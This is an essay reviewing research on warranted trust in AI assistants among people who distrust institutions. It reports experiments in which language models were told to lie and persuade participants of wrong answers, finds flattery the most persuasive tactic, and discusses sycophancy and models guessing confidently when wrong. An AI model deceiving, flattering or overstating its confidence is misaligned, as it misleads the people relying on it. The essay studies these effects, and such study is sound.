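# How AI assistants can earn warranted trust from communities that distrust institutions

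## What warranted trust means and who lacks trust in institutions

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them for recipes and homework, and for questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a newspaper or a government office. Some of these people have little *institutional trust*, the expectation that bodies such as governments, health agencies, courts and news media are competent and act in good faith. Their reasons vary, and some are good. An assistant can be the only source of expert knowledge they will still consult, or it can look to them like part of the same establishment. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied when people believe a source and when they should.

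In an invented case, a mother distrusts her country's health agency on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because she thinks it once played down the side effects of another drug. Two days before her son is due his second dose, she asks an AI assistant whether the vaccine is more dangerous than measles. The assistant correctly says no and cites the same figures as the agency. She recognises the figures and rejects the answer. In a second version of the case, the boy had a severe allergic reaction to his first dose, which is a standard medical reason not to give a second, but the assistant tells her to go ahead anyway. She believes it because its replies have been long and courteous, unlike any she had from the agency.

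Closing the window was an error of *dismissal*, which means rejecting what an assistant says when it is right, or not consulting it at all. Believing the bad advice was an error of *over-trust*, which means accepting what an assistant says when it is wrong. Anything that merely makes her more willing to believe the assistant, such as a warmer tone, will reduce dismissal but increase over-trust.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives two real examples of this kind of error. Investors, including professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents, particularly in Germany and the UK, refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease, and so put their own and other people's children at risk of measles.

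### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree considerably about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows. A workable definition is that you trust someone when you expect them to do what you are counting on and leave yourself open to harm if they don't. Someone is *trustworthy* if they are competent, honest and well disposed towards the person who relies on them, whether or not that person believes it. For an AI assistant, the last condition depends on what its makers built it to do and for whose benefit, because an assistant is not well disposed in the way a friend is.

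Public debate often fails to distinguish trust from warranted trust. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), drawn from O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures, begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler should give up weapons first, then food, and trust last. But in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, she said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She would rather people trusted only the trustworthy, which means judging whether a particular party is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. For example, she might trust a schoolteacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

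If she is right, nobody can build trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. The most anyone can do is be trustworthy and offer evidence that outsiders can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence that it stands behind what it sells. The lecture on audit describes the opposite case, in which institutions publish reports too turgid and complex for the public to judge them by. An assistant's maker has a similar problem, because the mother on Tuesday night cannot use its test results, however many it publishes.

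Computer scientists have made the distinction testable. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) hold that a person trusts an AI system when they believe it will keep to some "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person is counting on, such as correct answers about vaccines. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes that trust.

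A person's trust in an AI system is warranted if deliberately making the system's answers worse would lower that trust. If it wouldn't, the trust rests on something else. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but someone who trusts a system for its looks would go on trusting it after the model got worse.

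Warranted trust is a stricter standard than the right amount of trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that not all appropriate trust is warranted. The mother might rely on an assistant as much as it deserves only because she likes its manner. She would be right by luck, and the next update could make her wrong without changing anything she can see. Warranted trust in the full sense is caused by trustworthiness and stays in proportion to it.

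Distrust can be warranted too. Jacovi and colleagues count it as a success when users distrust a system to keep a contract that it cannot keep. Trusting a system more than it deserves leads people to misuse it, and if they trust it too little, they don't use it even when it would be useful.

Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources. One is reasoning that the user can follow and finds sound, as when a doctor backs up her claims with respectable studies. The other is a record of performance, as when a doctor has made correct diagnoses for years. Both are harder to establish with a person who distrusts institutions. She may not respect the studies that other people do, and the public often learns of a record of performance through an expert who vouches for it. The mother's difficulty was knowing which expert to trust. Jacovi and colleagues concede that this is a matter of trust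 between people, which their account of trust in AI does not settle.

### How people check what they hear

*Epistemic vigilance* is a name for the mental checks people apply to what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people need information from one another, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, so a listener who believed everything would suffer for it. They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where you keep half an eye on where everyone is heading, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when somebody looks careless or aggressive. Vigilance in this sense doesn't require a suspicious frame of mind. It is the opposite of blind trust, but ordinary trust depends on it.

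Some psychologists think people believe first and check afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If that is right, a parent asking about her own child's vaccine is very unlikely to accept an answer automatically, because it matters to her whether the answer is true.

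Listeners can direct their vigilance at the speaker or at the content. They decide whom to believe by judging the speaker's competence and benevolence, meaning whether the speaker knows the truth and intends to tell them. They can also decide what to believe by considering whether a claim fits with what they already believe and whether the reasons offered for it are good. Sperber and colleagues take from the philosopher Paul Grice the example of someone who sets out a logical argument. Such a speaker wants the premises to persuade the listener and does not ask the listener to take anything on trust.

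A speaker who fails a distrustful listener's check on the source may still persuade her on the content, so long as she can follow the reasons and test them. That condition is hard to meet. The mother cannot rerun a vaccine trial, so sooner or later she has to judge whether to trust whoever ran it.

People's checks on the speaker are also crude. Deciding topic by topic how far to trust each person takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each face was. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Even people with training are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour. An AI assistant's fluent prose and agreeable manner are similarly superficial cues.

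Psychologists call how believable a source seems its *source credibility*, which they usually divide into perceived expertise and perceived honesty. Early research found that viewers who took an Army orientation film for propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who took it for information, but the first group may have been suspicious of everything. To isolate the effect of the source, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave identical articles to students in a history course at Yale and changed only the source named at the end.

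Each student read four articles, on the sale of antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Two were attributed to sources that the students generally trusted and two to sources they did not. The article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students had rated trustworthy five days earlier, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had. Each article had a version for and a version against. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, so the main analysis covers 244 readings.

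The students learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after the trusted sources and 81.5% after the distrusted ones. But their opinions shifted more under a trusted name. Hovland and Weiss subtracted the students who moved away from an article's conclusion from those who moved towards it, which left a net change in 23.0% of readings under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one. On submarines, the figures were 36.0% and zero. On cinemas, the distrusted source had slightly more effect, at 16.7% against 12.9%. Students mostly judged the same text less fair, and its conclusion less justified, when it had a distrusted name under it.

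This is discouraging for a health agency facing the mother. The students learned the facts but discounted them, so she might well discount more facts from the agency too. Those facts might still persuade her later if she forgot where she heard them. Hovland and Weiss tested the students again after four weeks and reported that scepticism had faded as students stopped connecting the material with its source. But Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people in all and found no delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source. The original study is also a limited guide because the Yale students in 1951 were judging material from sources such as *Pravda*, not deciding about their own child's health.

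### Who distrusts institutions, and why

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that consults the public about AI, surveyed roughly 1,000 people around the world in each of several rounds between March and August 2025. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes trust in traditional institutions as low. Respondents trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives or faith and community leaders. Compared with faith and community leaders, 12.45% more people said they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and distrust of these leaders was 13.3 percentage points higher than distrust of chatbots. Respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

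Low trust is uneven, and the pattern is not new. In a 2007 British poll by Ipsos MORI, cited by O'Neill, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Whether trust has fallen over time is less clear than most commentary assumes. In her audit lecture, O'Neill said that polls generally show falling trust in the people whom institutions hold to account. But in her talk on rebuilding trust, she saw little evidence of decline in polls over twenty years, with judges and nurses still near the top and politicians and journalists near the bottom.

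Her deeper complaint is that polls ask for one answer about a whole profession. A sensible person asked whether they trust fishmongers will answer, "To do what?" In daily life, people trust some members of a profession in some matters, based on what they know about them.

Pollsters also group together people who distrust institutions for different reasons. Some do so because they or their communities have been mistreated. Such mistreatment often contributes to *medical mistrust*, a suspicion of health care providers and institutions that members of a group often share. Distrust that comes from mistreatment is closest to what O'Neill calls a judgement, because it rests on evidence about a particular institution, which could in principle provide better evidence by behaving better.

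Partisan distrust depends on who is in charge. A voter may believe a health agency under one government and disbelieve it under the next, without having learned anything new about its laboratories. Such a voter will want to know whose side an assistant's makers are on. General suspicion is a broader habit of doubting anyone who speaks with authority. Hovland and Weiss feared that this trait might explain the results with the Army film. An assistant's good record may not reduce this suspicion much, because somebody in authority has to vouch for the record.

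The same person can hold several of these kinds of distrust at once, and a survey with one question about trust in government cannot separate them. The distinction still matters because only some distrust is mistaken. A patient who avoids a clinic that treated her badly is not making a mistake, and an assistant that talked her out of her caution would not be helping her.

### Does distrust spread to AI or drive people towards it?

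One hypothesis is that people who distrust institutions such as governments and newspapers will also distrust AI assistants, because large companies make them and they often repeat what official bodies publish. The rival hypothesis is that distrust drives people towards AI, because a machine seems neutral and has no career to protect. The first predicts the mother who closes the window, and the second predicts the mother who follows bad advice. Anyone designing an assistant for distrustful people would want to know which is more common.

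More research supports the view that distrust of institutions spreads to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 works on public attitudes to AI, reports that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. Trust in AI diagnosis may come partly from trust in the health system. But only 16 of the works deal with generative AI, the kind behind AI assistants, and many concern AI in settings such as health care, policing and public administration. A patient who distrusts a hospital has more reason to distrust the hospital's software than a program on her own phone that the hospital had no part in.

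Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. Participants rated DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT, which is American, on *cognitive trust* (whether it works well and reliably) and *affective trust* (whether they would share their worries with it and expect support). They also rated the Chinese government and its handling of AI. DeepSeek scored higher overall, by 0.08 points out of 5 on cognitive trust and 0.26 on affective trust. Huang and colleagues then estimated how people with institutional trust one standard deviation below and above the average would rate each assistant.

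| Trust in the assistant (out of 5) | Lower institutional trust (about 2.9) | Higher institutional trust (about 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cognitive | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| ChatGPT, cognitive | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek, affective | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| ChatGPT, affective | 3.11 | 3.25 |

In Huang and colleagues' study, people with lower institutional trust had less trust in both DeepSeek and ChatGPT. DeepSeek's lead shrank or vanished among them, but only because their trust in it dropped further. Huang and colleagues had reasoned that people who distrust the government might turn to foreign models because they seem independent, but the results fit better with distrust of institutions extending to AI. The evidence is limited, though. "Lower" trust here sits near the middle of the scale, so the figures do not describe people who thoroughly distrust the state. The sample also did not include anyone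 whose distrust had put them off AI altogether. Institutional trust correlates only weakly with cognitive trust (0.28) and affective trust (0.22), accounting for roughly 8% and 5% of the variation.

The drop for ChatGPT is odd, because a Chinese user who thinks poorly of Chinese officials has no evident reason to trust an American product less. Perhaps some people are more trusting in general, or more inclined to choose high numbers on any survey scale.

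By contrast, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, propose that people who distrust other people shift their reliance to AI, which they call "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They favoured AI most for factual questions, such as what year the light bulb was invented. In a statistical model of three situations where students favoured AI, those with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

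However, the model predicted choices poorly. Its ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, was 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas emphasize its average precision of 0.86 or better, but that measure runs high whenever most people make the same choice. A separate model for identifying the students who chose AI most did somewhat better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74.

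The design is also flawed because students had to pick one of five guides and could not answer "nobody". A student who distrusts priests, peers and adults could only pick a machine, so the forced choice explains some of the supposed shift towards AI. The study also measured trust in kinds of people, of whom only the priest might represent an institution.

The Collective Intelligence Project's surveys are larger and ask about institutions directly, but they cannot show whether people who distrust institutions turn to AI instead. In three rounds, people tended to agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and slightly more agreed each time. The project writes of trust "shifting" from governments to chatbots, but comparing average trust in each cannot show whether any individual's trust shifted. For example, if 40 of 100 people trust both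 their representatives and chatbots, and another 15 trust only chatbots, then chatbots are more trusted overall, but only 15 of the 60 people who distrust their representatives trust chatbots. The published averages could therefore be the same even if distrust of government spreads to AI.

The same surveys found that people trust their chatbots but not the companies behind them, although the questions differed slightly. The chatbot question was about acting in the respondent's best interests, and the company question was about doing what is right. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. In Britain, three in five people are not fans of the large AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*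 (Hale, 2026), though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms rate far lower.

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) also reports that people trust the makers of AI less than the technology, but in the European and American surveys it cites, most people don't trust the technology either. This is hard to reconcile with the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that chatbot users have confidence in their chatbots. Part of the explanation may be that "AI" makes people think of job losses and surveillance, while "your AI chatbot" reminds them of something that helped with a letter last week. O'Neill's question "To do what?" applies here as well.

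If people can distrust a company and still trust its product, distrust does not spread automatically, even between things so closely connected. But the company decides what the assistant will and won't say, so checking for benevolence, in Sperber and colleagues' terms, should mean checking the company. A user who trusts the chatbot without considering its maker may have skipped that check.

All of these findings are correlations or simple comparisons, so they should be read with caution. Low trust in people might lead someone to use AI, or months of relying on AI might reduce their trust in people, a possibility that Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas raise. Age, education or a generally trusting temperament could influence both. People's survey responses about trust may also differ from how they act on an AI's answers. And the rival hypotheses could each be true of different people, or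 of the same person on different topics, so a weak average correlation may hide strong ones in opposite directions.

None of these researchers recorded whether the assistant was right, so a larger survey of the same kind would still not show whether people's trust was warranted. A respondent who rates her trust in a chatbot at four out of five may trust it as much as she should or far too much. Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment that would distinguish these cases, in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again.

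## An experiment with advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave different groups of people advisers of different quality and compared how much each group came to rely on them.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated how confident they were. The questions were hard on purpose. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe on the pool drops a rock from the boat into the water. It falls, but only 19% of the students who tried the questions beforehand got that right.

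Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations it built up a record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

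### Reliance with and without feedback

The first experiment gave feedback to 123 students, and the second withheld it from another 128. In both, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or none. To make the adviser's job harder, its fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback.

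| Participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser right every time before | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
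| Experiment 4, feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied more on the adviser that had been right, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong adviser even did slightly better than the consistently right one (48% against 38%), though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The participants in the 67% all gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, because the last piece of advice in the third experiment was always false, so the figure isn't good news. They had some reason to follow the advice, since the adviser had been right four times out of four. By the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, trust in the feedback group was at least partly warranted, because it was lower when the adviser was worse. Trust that is warranted in this sense can still lead to over-trust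 on a particular question.

People also adjusted less than they should have. In the first experiment, students who had watched the adviser fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its advice on the fifth question. They also could not tell why it kept failing. They rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as an instruction to mislead them (5.9), which was the actual cause. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, they had noticed a problem with the speaker but could not tell whether it was one of competence or benevolence.

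Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "is lost rather than gained". That may be a little strong, because most of the claims in those first conversations were true, and people are easier to persuade of true claims, which makes the 83% baseline too high. Against a fairer baseline, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. Bad records had a clearer effect, provided people saw them. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

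People could to some extent catch a bad adviser from its arguments alone, without an answer key. Across the four experiments, participants who were 90% sure of their original answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to change their minds in response to a true claim than a false one. For participants who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. So people resisted falsehoods mainly when they already felt they knew the answer, and people seldom consult an assistant in that situation.

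More surprisingly, rejecting an adviser's false claims did not make students warier of it. Students in the no-feedback groups turned down many of the bad adviser's early claims, then trusted it on the last question as much as other students trusted the good one. People are often advised to test an assistant on something they already know. These students had in effect done that, but drew no lesson from it. The test might also have misled them, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

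The missing feedback is a bigger problem for the mother with the vaccine question than it was for the students. They got the correct answers from the experiment and had no reason to doubt them. She would probably get hers from the health agency, or from researchers she distrusts for similar reasons. Jones and colleagues leave open whether feedback works when people do not fully trust whoever provides it.

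### AI advisers, human advisers and flattery

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some of them so that one tried to persuade the other. The rest talked to GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human persuader's answer 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI a lot but barely helped the human persuaders.

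We can't infer much about doctors or teachers from this comparison, because the human advisers were strangers who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, often one they had just rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One of these false statements was that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, who had real experts in mind, trusted their family doctors more than chatbots.

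In the third experiment, half the students had no conversation and saw only one line from "the LLM Assistant" stating its answer. That line persuaded 17% of them to abandon a correct answer, while a conversation persuaded 42% of the other half. An assistant that can argue for a wrong answer can therefore do much more harm than one that only states it.

To find out what made the arguments work, Jones and colleagues had an AI model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as using mathematics or appealing to authority. Flattery was the feature most consistently associated with success. When the adviser's opening message contained flattery, the odds that the participant would come to agree were 2.49 times as high. For example, if 70% of participants agreed without flattery, about 85% would agree with it. However, the experiment did not assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have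 flattered people who were already starting to agree. Controlling for what participants wrote first reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

Trust gained through flattery would survive a decline in the quality of the answers, so it is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test. Such flattery is closely related to *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, which has since caused trouble in a widely used product. Appeals to authority tended to go with failure, but they appeared in only 6% of conversations, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other features, so this is weak evidence about how to reach distrustful people.

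Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not.

The samples limit how far these results generalize. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults whose first language was English, but all of them got feedback, so the results without feedback come only from students. Participants earned nothing for being right. Sperber and colleagues' objection to the Monishna experiments may apply here too, since few people have a reason to care about questions like the one about a rock in a canoe. Jones and colleagues expect similar results for other factual questions but are unsure about subjects tied to people's identities, such as politics. They also did not sort participants by trust in institutions.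 The students seem to have started out trusting, and someone who suspects that AI companies are in league with the government may start with far less trust.

### Counting the two errors

When an adviser is always wrong, as in this experiment, the best policy is to reject all its advice. Real assistants are right much of the time, so people who distrust them can miss good advice. An invented example shows how to compare that loss with the harm of accepting bad advice.

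Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Person A accepts 95% of its answers at random. Person B distrusts it and accepts 40%, also at random. Person C checks the answers as well as she can, and accepts 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. To add up their errors, we can count each right answer they reject as one point. Each wrong answer they accept might count as one point or several.

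| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 32 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-trust) | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Right answers rejected (dismissal) | 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Total cost if being misled costs 1 | 23 | 56 | 12 |
| Total cost if being misled costs 4 | 80 | 80 | 24 |
| Total cost if being misled costs 10 | 194 | 128 | 48 |

If being misled does *k* units of harm, A's total harm is 19*k* + 4 and B's is 8*k* + 48. A does better when *k* is below 4 and B does better when it is above 4, even though B rejects more than half of the good advice. People who have been badly hurt by official advice may have good reason to put *k* well above 4. If so, blanket distrust is a better policy for them than blanket trust, and it would be a mistake to call it irrational.

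The figure is 4 because the assistant gives four right answers for every wrong one. If an assistant were right 95 times in 100, accepting fewer of its answers at random would be worthwhile only if being misled were more than 19 times as bad as missing a right answer. As assistants improve, blanket distrust becomes harder to justify, except on questions where a mistake would be very serious.

C does better than B however harmful each kind of error is, because she makes fewer of both. She also does better than A unless being misled is less than about a quarter as harmful as missing good advice, which is rarely true of anything important. But a fourth person, who never consulted the assistant, would miss 80 right answers and never be misled, and would do better even than C if being misled were more than 18 times as harmful as missing good advice. That could well be the case when the question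 is whether to give a second dose to a child who reacted badly to the first. The boy's mother should ask a doctor who knows his history, however good she is at checking an assistant.

A friendlier tone would only make B more like A, and a stern disclaimer would only do the reverse. To reduce both errors, a person needs some sign of which answers are wrong, which C must be getting from somewhere. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, only the answer key reliably separated good advisers from bad ones.

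### Whether stated uncertainty can replace feedback

An assistant could in principle supply the sign itself by saying when it is unsure. This works only if it hedges mostly when it is wrong and people respond sensibly to the hedges.

Language models' hedges are currently a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured hedging in answers from several models and found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged answers. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

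Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which vaccine the person meant by "the second dose." A model that answers such a question has to guess what the person means. Of the answers, 52.0% were wrong, and only 5.7% stated the guess or pointed out the missing information.

Applying these rates to the worked example assumes that a more accurate assistant would hedge in the same pattern. Suppose person D accepts every answer except the hedged ones. She would avoid about 5 of the 20 wrong answers and lose about 9 of the 80 right ones. She would dismiss about as much good advice as C, but accept almost four times as many errors. At a cost ratio of 4, her total is 69, compared with 80 for A and 24 for C, so listening to hedges helps her, but much less than checking would.

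The trouble may lie partly in how models express uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence. It also cites an argument that people can build trust on imperfect knowledge if the assistant is honest about its uncertainty. That seems plausible, but only if the hedges are accurate.

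People use hedges well when the hedges are accurate. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew where the AI was wrong put hedges on exactly those turns. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed, from 79% to 74%. The researchers also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance dropped by 15.8 points on the wrong turns that carried a hedge and by 18.4 points on correct turns overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether these hedges had any effect. If they did, they made people more cautious in general, like B, and no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones.

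Designers can also mark uncertainty on the screen without changing the model's wording, but such marks sometimes backfire. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they took the marks as a substitute for looking things up.

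*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of *factuality indicators*, which are labels, percentages or source icons meant to help a reader judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

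People could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy. Signals of high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did, and they helped wrong answers as much as right ones. Falsely labeling a wrong answer "high confidence" could therefore cancel out the small difference people had noticed.

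Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust rose or fell sharply, and which kind of indicator they had seen no longer mattered. This fits what Jones and colleagues found, since in both cases feedback outweighed anything the assistant had offered in its own favor. Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen a high-confidence signal. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of low confidence. That would probably reduce over-trust, but it would also put labels expressing doubt on correct answers, and readers like B already reject too many correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

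Even an accurate label can mislead people who misunderstand it. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant 85% of the answer came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, 79% thought it important to know when an AI was unsure about health advice, but asking the AI how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the checks they made. They were more likely to search online or look at the AI's sources, which at least let them check a claim against something outside the assistant.

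Confidence labels are also claims by the assistant, so a person who doubts its answers has no better reason to believe what it says about their reliability. She could learn whether "high confidence" means anything only by finding out how such answers turned out, and she lacks that feedback. Stated uncertainty can help someone who already has some grounds for trusting the assistant, but it cannot provide those grounds.

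### How often leading models guess

An assistant can decline to give a doubtful answer instead of hedging it. This protects even person A, who would have ignored the hedge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models decline, using factual questions on subjects including health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, a partial answer or none.

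Leading models differ widely on this measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

The rate is calculated only from the questions a model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model can know a lot and still guess whenever it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, since replaced by a newer version, had the highest accuracy on the test page, with 68% of questions right. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22 questions in every 100. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59 right and 5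 wrong.

Someone who accepted every answer would get about nine more right answers per 100 questions from Fable 5.1 than from Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon would serve her better if being misled were more than about half as bad as missing a right answer. For a careful checker like C, who catches most wrong answers herself, being misled would have to be more than about 2.4 times as bad. People who can't check an assistant's answers most need one that admits ignorance.

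The test measures what a model can recall, so an assistant that looks things up may guess less often. The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since changed the questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the newer model guesses more. When an assistant moves to a new model, someone who had slowly learned how far to trust the old one would have to learn this again, and probably wouldn't know it.

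## Conspiracy believers in conversation with a chatbot

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people, so anyone who believes one already has a reason to disbelieve what officials and experts say about it. Many psychologists expected counterevidence to fail with believers, and most attempts at correction have done little. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which even direct fact-checking and alternative explanations lowered belief only modestly.

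A chatbot did better. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had most of them argue about it with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model.

Each participant described a theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed these answers into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50. They then gave the model the person's theory, reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing. The conversation ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group chatted with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Afterwards, everyone rated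 their sentence again.

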